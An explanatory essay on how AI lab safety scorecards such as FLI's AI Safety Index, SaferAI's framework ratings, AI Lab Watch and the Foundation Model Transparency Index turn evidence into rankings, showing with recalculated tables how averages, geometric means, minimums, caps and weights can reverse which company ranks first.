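# How aggregation rules shape the rankings of AI labs on safety

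## How AI lab safety scorecards turn evidence into a rank

An AI safety scorecard is a published assessment that ranks AI companies by scoring or grading them on safety. Of the four main scorecards, three grade what companies do, or promise to do, about the dangers of their systems, and the fourth measures transparency, meaning how much a company discloses about its models. Each reduces a large body of evidence, mostly from the companies' own publications, to one figure per company. The four scorecards do not always rank the companies in the same order.

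Scorecards use different terms for similar parts. An indicator is the smallest thing a scorecard assesses, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws). A domain is a group of indicators that gets its own score, such as risk assessment or governance. Graders read the evidence and assign the scores. An aggregation rule combines many scores into one, for example by taking the average, the minimum or a majority vote. A rank reversal happens when two companies swap places because of the rule rather than new evidence.

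### Who issues the scorecards and what they cover

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these scorecards. The institute (FLI), an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The fourth edition, of July 2026, grades nine companies: five American-owned developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese ones (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and the French company Mistral. Its six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The evidence includes laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities, lawsuits over chatbots and public statements by chief executives.

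SaferAI, a research nonprofit, examines much less evidence, but more closely. It rates only safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies set out how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the twelve companies that had published such a policy after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It excludes research papers and the reports that accompany new models. These documents may describe something a company did once and has not committed to repeating, and large companies publish far more of them than small ones do.

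In AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies on what they were doing to prevent catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Nobody has updated the site since 15 September 2025, so its scores are now mainly useful as a worked example of unequal weights.

The transparency scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). A foundation model is a large, general AI model on which other products run. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the index's third edition on 9 December 2025 and named Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT as the universities behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on whether they disclose information such as the sources of their training data, the energy used in training and the results of risk evaluations. Like FLI's index, it covers bug bounties,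 whistleblower protection and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). However, a company can earn a point by disclosing something alarming, so a high rank is evidence of openness and only indirectly of safety.

The scorecards also borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators and underlying evidence for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, and it built on AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research. Its own reviewers did the grading, but because of the shared material, agreement between these scorecards is not entirely independent confirmation.

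### One grade, from evidence to letter

OpenAI's overall grade in FLI's 2026 index, a C, is a useful example because it lies right at a boundary between grades. FLI's staff began by collecting company documents, news reports, benchmark results (scores on standard tests) and other research groups' findings. On 20 April 2026 they e-mailed the companies a 35-question survey, which OpenAI and four others answered. They stopped collecting on 3 June and arranged the material in grading sheets, one set for each domain. For each indicator, the sheets contain an explanation of what it covers and why it matters, followed by what is known about each company.

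There are 37 indicators: six in risk assessment, nine in current harms, ten in information sharing and four in each of the other three domains. Reviewers do not grade the indicators individually. They read all the indicators in a domain, which the Future of Life Institute describes as "a collection of facts about the companies", and then grade the domain as a whole.

Seven outside experts in AI research and governance gave each company one letter grade per domain, using a short scale as a guide. For current harms, an A means no meaningful safety failures, a C means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly under control, and an F means widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards. The scale is absolute, so in principle every company could get an A, or an F. FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators, and the experts could give more weight to whichever they thought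 most important.

Reviewers had to weigh quite different evidence to give OpenAI a single grade, a C+. Two reviewers thought its risk assessment covered the broadest range of dangers. But OpenAI had indicated that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad use inside the company. Neither OpenAI nor any of the other companies had tested the flagship models in the index with human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm.

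The rest is arithmetic. FLI converts letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. Since reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, different domains can rest on different sets of people. OpenAI ended up with a C+ for risk assessment, a C for current harms, a C+ for safety frameworks, a D+ for existential safety, a C for governance and a B- for information sharing. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, each of which counts for one sixth:

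overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6 = 2.28

Doing this with the printed letters gives 2.10 instead. The gap is consistent with FLI using finer domain scores in its calculation, then rounding them down to letters for display. Another sign of finer scores is that FLI names OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+.

Lastly, FLI converts the number back to a letter. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 gets a C. All nine overall letters are consistent with rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic's 2.66 a B- (2.7) instead of a C+. (FLI's report is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, with a C in the table and a C+ in the text on the results.) In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI had 2.31 and a C+, so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade by one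 step.

FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can follow the procedure but cannot check how seven reviewers' grades were combined into a domain score. They also cannot tell whether a C+ reflects general agreement or a split between B's and D's.

### Scores that start at the indicator

SaferAI's researchers give each company a percentage score on 65 criteria, grouped into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. One criterion is whether a company defines, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that only acknowledges it gets 10%, and the higher possible scores are 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Scoring twelve companies on all 65 criteria produces 780 scores. One researcher did the initial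 scoring for three of the dimensions, and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until little disagreement was left.

Within each dimension, the researchers weight each criterion by how much they think it matters for managing risk. For some pairs of criteria, they take the higher score instead of an average, because a company can reach the same goal in two ways. For example, a company that commits to robust evaluation by outsiders can get full marks without doing the evaluation itself. The four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49% average to 34%. The researchers publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the result. This is an advantage over FLI's procedure. However, the scores cover a much narrower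 subject, and a company that does careful work and writes little of it into its framework will score badly.

AI Lab Watch also used a weighted average, but with unequal weights at the top level. A copy of its table from 13 July 2025 has seven categories:

- risk assessment, 27%
- scheming risk prevention, 21% (scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims its makers did not intend)
- boosting safety research, 14%
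- misuse prevention, 12%
- preparation for extreme security, 12%
- sharing of risk information, 8%
- planning, 6%

Anthropic's 44% in risk assessment contributed about 12 points (0.27 × 44) to its total score of 27%, and its 68% for boosting safety research contributed 9.5. The other five categories together added only 6.

FMTI has the simplest rule. It marks each of its 100 indicators yes or no, and the score is the number of yeses. It does not weight domains separately, so each domain counts in proportion to its number of indicators. The resources that go into a model account for up to 34 points, the model itself for 30, and its distribution and use for 36.

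### The latest results

| Scorecard | Date of evidence | Results, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (grade points, maximum 4.3) | Up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), Meta 1.32 (D+), Z.ai 0.88 (D-), Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (D-), xAI 0.65 (F), DeepSeek 0.47 (F), Mistral 0.33 (F) |
| SaferAI, from Stelling and colleagues | 2025; for Anthropic, its policy of May 2025 | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% |
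| AI Lab Watch | 13 July 2025 | Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI 3%, Microsoft 3%, DeepSeek 1% |
| FMTI, from Wan and colleagues (points out of 100) | Before October 2025 | Top group, average 78: IBM 95, Writer, AI21 Labs 66. Middle group, average 36: Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek 32, Meta, Alibaba 26. Bottom group, average 15: Mistral, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

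The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba in the last row come from the project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The SaferAI row predates SaferAI's latest revision, which the Future of Life Institute dates to July 2026. The AI Lab Watch row is from two months before that site's last update.

The figures in different rows are not comparable. SaferAI's percentages are low partly because its researchers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still get only 51%. Within a row, some companies are ranked apart by very small differences. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a grade point, and in SaferAI's ratings one percentage point separates Anthropic from OpenAI, and Meta from Google DeepMind.

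### What the makers of a scorecard have to decide

Some pairs of companies keep the same order under any reasonable aggregation rule. In the AI Lab Watch table, Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta in all seven categories, so no choice of weights would put Meta ahead. The order of Anthropic and OpenAI in the transparency index would also be hard to reverse, because Wan and colleagues found only two indicators that OpenAI satisfied and Anthropic did not. In SaferAI's ratings, however, the order of these two companies depends on the weights. OpenAI leads on risk identification and on risk analysis and evaluation, while Anthropic leads on risk treatment and governance. Equal weights put Anthropic ahead, but giving enough extra weight to the first two dimensions would put OpenAI ahead.

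A scorecard's ranking therefore depends on several choices, whether or not they are written down. One is whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. All four scorecards allow this because they use averages or counts, which add everything together. For example, OpenAI's B- for sharing information offsets part of its D+ for existential safety. Other choices are the weights, the scale and the cutoffs between letter grades.

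The evidence about a company can also conflict. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thought Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but they marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against criticism. Graders who went by the written policy would have reached a different result. Graders also disagree with each other. FLI averages its reviewers' grades, while SaferAI's researchers work towards agreement. Some of FLI's reviewers found little to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers either. Other evidence is plentiful because it takes little effort to produce. The four companies without a safety framework got some credit in that domain for signing general commitments, and answering FLI's survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

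A scorecard's makers must also set an evidence window, the period from which they accept evidence, because old tests and promises can go out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced the policy behind its 34% score in February 2026. Raters can also have conflicts of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ratings. Credit rating agencies have a much longer record with such conflicts. Readers who consult several scorecards have an aggregation problem of their own, because they must either merge the rankings or decide which one to use.

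## Whether a strong domain may offset a weak one

In all four scorecards, a point gained in one domain offsets a point lost in any other domain of equal weight. This property is called compensation. Other formulas limit or prevent it, and some of them rank a different company first when applied to SaferAI's published scores.

### Four formulas and their exchange rates

Suppose a company has scores x₁, x₂, … xₙ in n domains, with weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ that add up to 1. The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

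A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With four equal weights, this is the fourth root of the product of the scores:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

The minimum is simply the lowest score:

M = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

The power mean is a family of formulas that contains all three:

P = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

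The makers of a scorecard that used a power mean would choose its exponent, p. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can offset a weak one. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest domain score as p falls towards minus infinity.

The practical difference lies in the exchange rate between domains, meaning how many points in domain j make up for one point lost in domain i. To find it, compare how much the overall score moves after a small change in each domain. A small change in xᵢ moves the power mean by wᵢ × xᵢ^(p−1) × P^(1−p) times that change. Dividing this by the same expression for domain j cancels the last factor and leaves:

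points of j per point of i = (wᵢ / wⱼ) × (xⱼ / xᵢ)^(1−p)

For the arithmetic mean, the exponent is zero, so the rate is the ratio of the weights for every company. For the geometric mean, the rate is that ratio multiplied by xⱼ / xᵢ, so it depends on the company's own scores, and points in its weaker domains count for more. Under the minimum, gains in other domains cannot offset a point lost in the weakest one. Losing a point in any other domain does not lower the overall score unless that domain becomes the weakest.

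SaferAI gives Anthropic 21% for risk analysis and evaluation and 49% for risk governance, and weights the two equally. Under the arithmetic mean, one extra point of governance makes up for one point lost in risk analysis. Under the geometric mean it takes 49/21, or about 2.3 points, and under the harmonic mean (p = −1) about 5.4. The last two rates hold only for small changes, and a full drop from 21 to 20 takes 2.45 points of governance under the geometric mean.

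### SaferAI's ratings under three formulas

The table below applies the three main formulas, with equal weights, to the scores that Stelling and colleagues give each company in SaferAI's four dimensions. The last three columns are recalculated from rounded scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
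|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 17 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20.3 | 19.2 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 11 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
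| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5 |

The arithmetic mean puts Anthropic a point ahead of OpenAI, but the geometric mean puts OpenAI ahead by about 0.7 points and the minimum puts it ahead by 7. Both alternatives favour more even scores, and OpenAI's are all within ten points of each other, while Anthropic's range over 28. The order can reverse without an extreme formula. In the power mean, the two companies change places when p falls to about 0.4, which lies between the arithmetic mean (p = 1) and the geometric mean (p = 0).

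A similar reversal occurs lower down. xAI is half a point ahead of NVIDIA on the arithmetic mean but a point behind on the geometric mean, because xAI scored only 5% for risk treatment. xAI writes in its framework that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" but does not describe them, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for containment, the measures that protect a model from theft. Microsoft and Amazon tie on the arithmetic mean, but Amazon leads by 1.6 points on the geometric mean. Under the minimum, xAI drops from eighth place to joint last with Cohere, and Microsoft drops below Magic. G42 and Meta keep third and fourth place under all three formulas.

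Rounding could undo the reversal at the top, but only if most of the eight figures involved were rounded in OpenAI's favor. A better test is to use the scores in the appendix to Stelling and colleagues' paper, which differ slightly for several companies. OpenAI, for example, gets 25% instead of 28% for risk analysis and 39% instead of 35% for governance. With the appendix scores, OpenAI still leads Anthropic on the geometric mean, by 33.0 to 32.4, and on the minimum, by 25 to 21. NVIDIA also stays ahead of xAI on both.

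So SaferAI's evidence does not settle which of the two leading companies has the better framework. Anthropic ranks first if its strength in governance can offset its weakness in risk analysis point for point, but OpenAI does if such offsetting is even moderately limited.

### How one low score can decide everything

Formulas that limit how much a strong domain can offset a weak one depend heavily on the lowest scores, which may be wrong. The minimum is the extreme case, because any error in the weakest domain's score carries over in full to the overall result. The three-point discrepancy in OpenAI's risk analysis score would alone shift its arithmetic mean by 0.75 points, but would shift its minimum by all three.

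The minimum also has a downward bias that grows with the number of domains. Suppose a company deserves 30% in each of four domains, and graders are equally likely to score each domain five points too high or five too low. The errors tend to cancel in the average, but the minimum is 25% unless all four errors are upwards, which happens one time in 16. With six domains, all the errors are upwards only one time in 64. Splitting the domains more finely would therefore lower scores even if companies changed nothing.

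Another difficulty is that the minimum compares companies on different subjects. In SaferAI's table, it compares Meta's governance score with G42's score for risk identification and NVIDIA's for risk analysis. Some subjects are also harder to score well on than others. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would get 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis, so a low score for risk analysis partly reflects the state of the field.

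The geometric mean is less extreme, but it has a serious problem, because a single zero makes the overall score zero. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index an F counts as 0, and six of the nine companies have an F for existential safety: Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A geometric mean of the printed grades would give all six an overall score of 0. Meta and Mistral would tie, although their actual averages are 1.32 and 0.33. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would remain the top three in the same order, with scores of about 2.45, 2.05 and 1.87.

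Since FLI appears to round domain scores down to letters, some of these Fs may stand for small positive numbers. But if the geometric mean used the unpublished scores, it would depend on tiny differences. Suppose one reviewer gave Meta a D on existential safety and three others gave it an F. Its average in that domain would be 0.25, and with the printed letters for the other five domains, its geometric mean would be about 0.93. If the first reviewer had also given an F, the geometric mean would be 0, while the arithmetic mean would be only 0.04 lower.

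SaferAI's dimension scores contain no zeros, but only because each one averages many criteria. All twelve companies got 0% on whether they commit not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, so a geometric mean of the individual criteria would give every company a score of 0.

One possible repair is to add a constant to every score before taking the geometric mean. This removes the zeros, but the size of the constant then determines how much compensation the formula allows. If SaferAI's researchers added 25 points to each dimension score, Anthropic would be back in first place. The geometric mean makes sense only on a scale where zero really means that nothing is there, and the zero of a letter grade is a convention. (Scales have other effects on rankings too, as do changes in the weights.)

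### The Human Development Index

The makers of a much better-known index have already tried the change from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes, ranks countries by combining life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formulas, where I_LE, I_S and I_Y are the three indicators after conversion to a common scale:

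- before 2010: HDI = (I_LE + I_S + I_Y) / 3
- since 2010: HDI = I_LE^(1/3) × I_S^(1/3) × I_Y^(1/3)

The new formula ended what economists call perfect substitutability, in which components trade off at a fixed rate however low one of them is. The usual argument for applying a geometric mean to AI safety scores is that it does the same.

Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, accepted that aim but objected to the tradeoffs the new index implied between its dimensions. Ravallion (2010) argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that it greatly reduced the implicit weight of a long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. A poor country could improve its HDI with a small rate of economic growth even if its health system collapsed and life expectancy fell. Ravallion also thought the index now valued extra schooling unreasonably highly, at many times its economic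 return.

The exchange rate formula shows how this happens. Take a poor country with an income indicator of 0.2 and a life expectancy indicator of 0.6. Under the old formula, offsetting a loss of 0.03 in life expectancy required a gain of 0.03 in income. Under the new one, the rate is 0.2/0.6, so a gain of about 0.01 is enough. The geometric mean protects the country's weakest component, which is income, and so lets a smaller income gain offset the same loss of life expectancy. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that an index combining income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life, and that the Human Development Reports had never discussed that price explicitly.

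The change also set off a public dispute about rankings. William Easterly and Laura Freschi, drawing on Ravallion's paper, complained that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the office that produces the index that the method should be judged on whether it made sense, and that its effect on any particular region was no reason to reject it. In response, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) kept the 2010 data fixed, changed only the formula, and showed that the geometric mean alone caused a sizeable fall for countries with low scores, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

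Rodríguez was right that an unwelcome ranking does not refute a formula. But the comparison on fixed data is useful because it separates the formula's effect on the ranking from the effect of countries' actions. Recalculating SaferAI's table has the same purpose.

Ravallion's objection also applies to safety scores. The geometric mean is meant to penalize weak domains, but it can let a small gain in a weak domain offset a larger loss in a stronger one. xAI scores 22% for risk identification and 5% for risk treatment. If its risk identification score fell by a fifth, to 17.6%, raising risk treatment to 6.25% would be enough to restore its geometric mean. Restoring its arithmetic mean would require raising risk treatment to 9.4%.

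Ravallion proposed an index from a family developed by the economist Chakravarty, which he thought could have avoided most of the trouble while still limiting substitution. However, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that although the Chakravarty indices have more sensible exchange rates than the HDI, the HDI produces more sensible rankings. The paper traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them. A scorecard's exchange rates and rankings therefore both need checking, since a formula can do well on one and badly on the other.

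### Caps, gates and penalties

A scorecard can also keep the arithmetic mean and add a rule that limits compensation only in certain cases.

A cap limits the overall score according to the weakest domain. Suppose FLI allowed no overall score to be more than one grade point above a company's lowest domain grade. Based on the printed letter grades, Anthropic's D+ for existential safety (1.3) would limit its overall score to 2.3 instead of 2.66. OpenAI has the same D+, but its 2.28 is already below the limit. Google DeepMind would fall from 2.01 to 2.0 and Meta from 1.32 to 1.0. No company would change places, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would shrink from 0.38 to 0.02. Unlike a geometric mean, a cap doesn't reduce the overall score to zero whenever one domain gets an F. It affects only companies with large gaps between their domain grades, but a capped score depends on a single grade, which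 is also the weakness of using the minimum.

A gate is a minimum standard that a company must meet before its average counts. If SaferAI required at least 10% in every dimension, seven of the twelve companies would pass. Microsoft would fail because it scored 7% for risk identification, and it would rank below NVIDIA despite having an average 2.5 points higher. Raising the requirement to 12% would also exclude Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA, whose lowest scores are all 11%. Gates work best when the standard is meaningful in itself, such as having published a safety framework. On a continuous scale, a one-point difference can determine whether a company passes.

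A penalty reduces the overall score when there is evidence of specific misconduct. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, use one to rank 135 countries and jurisdictions on how their governments govern AI. They average each country's scores in five equally weighted dimensions. Then they multiply the result by a factor that depends on how many kinds of unacceptable AI use by the national government they have documented, such as social scoring or mass biometric surveillance:

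| Categories documented | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 |

The penalty changes the top of the ranking. The Netherlands has the highest average before the penalty, 77.2, but a multiplier of 0.90 lowers its score to 69.5 and puts it in fifth place. Norway has no penalty and comes first with 75.3. France falls from second place to fourth.

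Still, no government can lose more than a tenth of its score. Each further category deducts less than the one before, and the fifth deducts nothing. The researchers recorded at most one case per category, so a single system and a nationwide programme count the same. Because the penalty is a percentage, countries that score well lose more points. One category lowers Spain's score by 2.6 points and Myanmar's by half a point. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not reflect the scale or severity of abuses, and that a government engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

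In FLI's index, by comparison, serious incidents affect the overall score only through the current harms domain, which is one sixth of the total. The 2026 edition added indicators for major safety incidents and for military use to that domain. A penalty on the overall score would give them more influence but might not change the order. Even if FLI applied the 0.90 multiplier to Anthropic alone, Anthropic would score 2.39 and still be ahead of OpenAI.

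SaferAI's researchers allow more compensation than an average does when they take the higher score of two practices that serve the same goal. (The power mean approaches this rule as p rises towards plus infinity.) For safeguards against misuse, for example, they give 60% of the weight to how precisely a company defines its measures and 40% to proof that the measures are sufficient. The company's score for committing to outside verification replaces that weighted average if it is higher. OpenAI scores 50% and 25% on the first two criteria, which gives a weighted average of 40%. It scores only 25% for outside verification, so its final score is 40%.

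The option did not change any company's score for these safeguards or for containment, where the same rule applies, because none of the twelve scored higher on outside verification than on its own measures. The rule is sound in principle, since good outside verification can substitute for a company's own proof, but it would be a mistake to extend it to practices that serve different purposes.

### When safety works like a chain

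How far a strong domain should offset a weak one depends on how the domains work together. Engineers distinguish safeguards in parallel, where any one can stop a failure, from steps in series, where every one has to work.

Suppose two independent filters screen requests to a model, and one catches 95% of dangerous requests while the other catches 50%. Together they let through 5% of 50%, or 2.5%, so the strong filter largely makes up for the weak one. But suppose a company has a 90% chance of noticing that a model has become dangerous and a 50% chance of acting on what it notices. The chance that it does both is 45%, and even if it were certain to notice, that would rise only to 50%, because the weaker step sets the limit.

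Multiplying the scores is the natural rule for a chain of this kind. With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks companies in the same order as the product of their scores, so it would be the right formula if each score were the probability that a step works. But scorecard percentages are not probabilities. On SaferAI's scale, 50% means a framework addresses a criterion moderately well and leaves important gaps.

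Still, SaferAI's four dimensions depend on one another in important ways. A company has to identify a risk before it can decide how much of it to accept. That decision should determine the thresholds at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and the safeguards then have to meet those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that companies were weak at identifying unknown risks and at defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they warn that these gaps may make the activities that depend on this work less effective. Their warning is an argument against letting a high governance score offset a low risk analysis score point for point, as their own average does.

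In xAI's case, FLI's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of the company's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding. Without that connection, better tests would add little protection. The reviewers can consider this when they grade each domain, but FLI grades risk assessment and safety frameworks separately and then takes the arithmetic mean, so a gain in one can offset a weakness in the other.

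There are good reasons for averaging in other cases, where a low score may not reflect a real weakness. When several measures are imperfect signs of the same quality, a low result on one of them may be an error, and averaging reduces its effect. FLI's evidence on current harms, for example, includes results from four sets of safety benchmarks. Averaging is also easier to defend when the scores describe documents. A framework that leaves out a step is weak evidence that the company skips it, because companies may do more than they write down.

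The evidence therefore favours different rules at different levels: taking the higher score for true alternatives, averaging repeated measures of one thing, and using a cap or a geometric mean for steps that depend on each other. A cap is safer than a geometric mean where zeros are common or the lowest scores are uncertain, if it is loose enough to allow for grading errors.

When domains concern separate harms, whether a strong one can offset a weak one cannot be settled by engineering, because it depends on how much a reader cares about each kind of harm. FLI's current harms domain includes users' privacy and how companies respond to incidents in which chatbots have allegedly hurt people, while its existential safety domain concerns future systems. Success in one does not affect success in the other. Under an equally weighted arithmetic mean, a grade point gained in one domain always makes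 up for a grade point lost in the other.

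## Weights, scales and grade boundaries

A scorecard that averages its domains also needs a weight for each one. SaferAI weights its four dimensions at 25% each, and a fairly small shift in those weights changes which company ranks first.

### How much weight it takes to swap two companies

Take two companies, A and B, and let dᵢ be A's score minus B's in domain i. A's overall lead is then:

lead = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

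Now give one domain, k, a weight of w, and let the other domains share the rest equally. If m is the average gap in those other domains, the lead becomes:

lead = w × dₖ + (1 − w) × m

The companies tie when the lead is zero, which happens at:

w = m / (m − dₖ)

Two companies can swap ranks only if dₖ and m have opposite signs, meaning that one is better in domain k and the other is better on average across the remaining domains.

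In the scores that Stelling and colleagues published for SaferAI, Anthropic is 6 points behind OpenAI on risk identification and 7 behind on risk analysis and evaluation, but 3 ahead on risk treatment and 14 ahead on risk governance. Anthropic's average gap on the first three is (−6 − 7 + 3) / 3, or −3.33. The two labs therefore tie when governance has a weight of 3.33 / (14 + 3.33), or 19.2%. At lower weights, OpenAI is first. The slightly different scores in the paper's appendix give a similar threshold, 18.9%.

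Moving about five percentage points of weight from governance to risk analysis is also enough to put OpenAI ahead. Raising the weight of risk analysis above 34%, or of risk identification above 36%, has the same effect if the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally. Changing the weight of risk treatment in this way never puts OpenAI ahead, because Anthropic leads both on that dimension and on the average of the other three.

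Reversing the order of Google DeepMind and Meta takes a slightly larger change in the weights. Google DeepMind trails Meta by 1 point on risk identification, 6 on analysis and 4 on governance, but leads by 7 on treatment. If the other three categories are weighted equally, it passes Meta once treatment counts for more than about 34% of the total. A reader who thinks safeguards matter more than the documentation around them could easily choose such a weight.

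Equal weights are a common default, but few people defend them as correct. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. It weights all seven equally but concedes that they are unlikely to be equally important.

The meaning of "equal weighting" also depends on whether a scorecard counts domains or indicators. The Future of Life Institute gives each of its six domains one sixth of the total, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If each of the 37 indicators counted equally, information sharing would get 27% of the weight and existential safety 11%. The companies rank in the same order either way when their scores are calculated from the printed letter grades.

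### Nominal and effective weight

A domain's nominal weight is the weight stated for it in the scorecard. In an arithmetic mean, nominal weights set how many points in one domain make up for a point lost in another, but they do not determine how much each domain influences the ranking. If every company has the same score in a domain, that domain has no influence on the ranking, whatever its weight.

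Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain the problem with a university dean who averages three scores for each member of staff: publications, teaching and administration. The dean wants them to matter equally and gives each a weight of one third. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two. Publications then account for seven ninths of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for one ninth each. (The paper prints a smaller figure for the last two, but the three shares have to add up to one.)

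Putting the scores on a common scale with equal variances doesn't fully solve this. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications. The squared correlation with the sum of the three scores is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts for about three times as much as publications.

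One measure of this influence is the effective weight, which the psychometricians Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968. For a domain with scores xᵢ and nominal weight wᵢ in an overall score y, it is:

effective weight = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / var(y)

A domain's effective weight is the share of the variation in overall scores that comes through that domain. For the twelve companies SaferAI rated, the effective weights are 20% for risk identification, 17% for risk analysis, 31% for risk treatment and 32% for risk governance. Governance has almost twice the influence of risk analysis, although both have a nominal weight of 25%. Governance scores range from 7 to 49%, while risk analysis scores range from 5 to 28%. This difference in spread favors Anthropic, whose largest lead over OpenAI is on governance.

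FLI's 2026 index has a similar imbalance. FLI publishes only letter grades for the domains, so the effective weights below are approximations based on those grades.

| Domain | Lowest and highest grade | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | F to B | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Risk assessment | F to C+ | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Information sharing | D- to B+ | 16.7% | 18.5% |
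| Safety frameworks | F to B- | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Current harms | F to B- | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Existential safety | F to D+ | 16.7% | 10.7% |

The difference between the best and worst grades for existential safety changes the overall score by only 0.22 points, compared with 0.43 for information sharing and 0.50 for governance. FLI writes that its index highlights existential safety, which the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Yet removing that domain from the average would leave the top four companies in the same order, even allowing for the rounding of scores to letter grades.

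Removing existential safety would, however, raise the companies' scores. Anthropic's average would be between 2.85 and 2.93, a B- instead of a C+, and OpenAI would have a C+ instead of a C. The domain therefore makes the leading companies look worse in absolute terms, as FLI intends, but does little to separate one company from another. This is a reasonable result if the companies are about equally unprepared.

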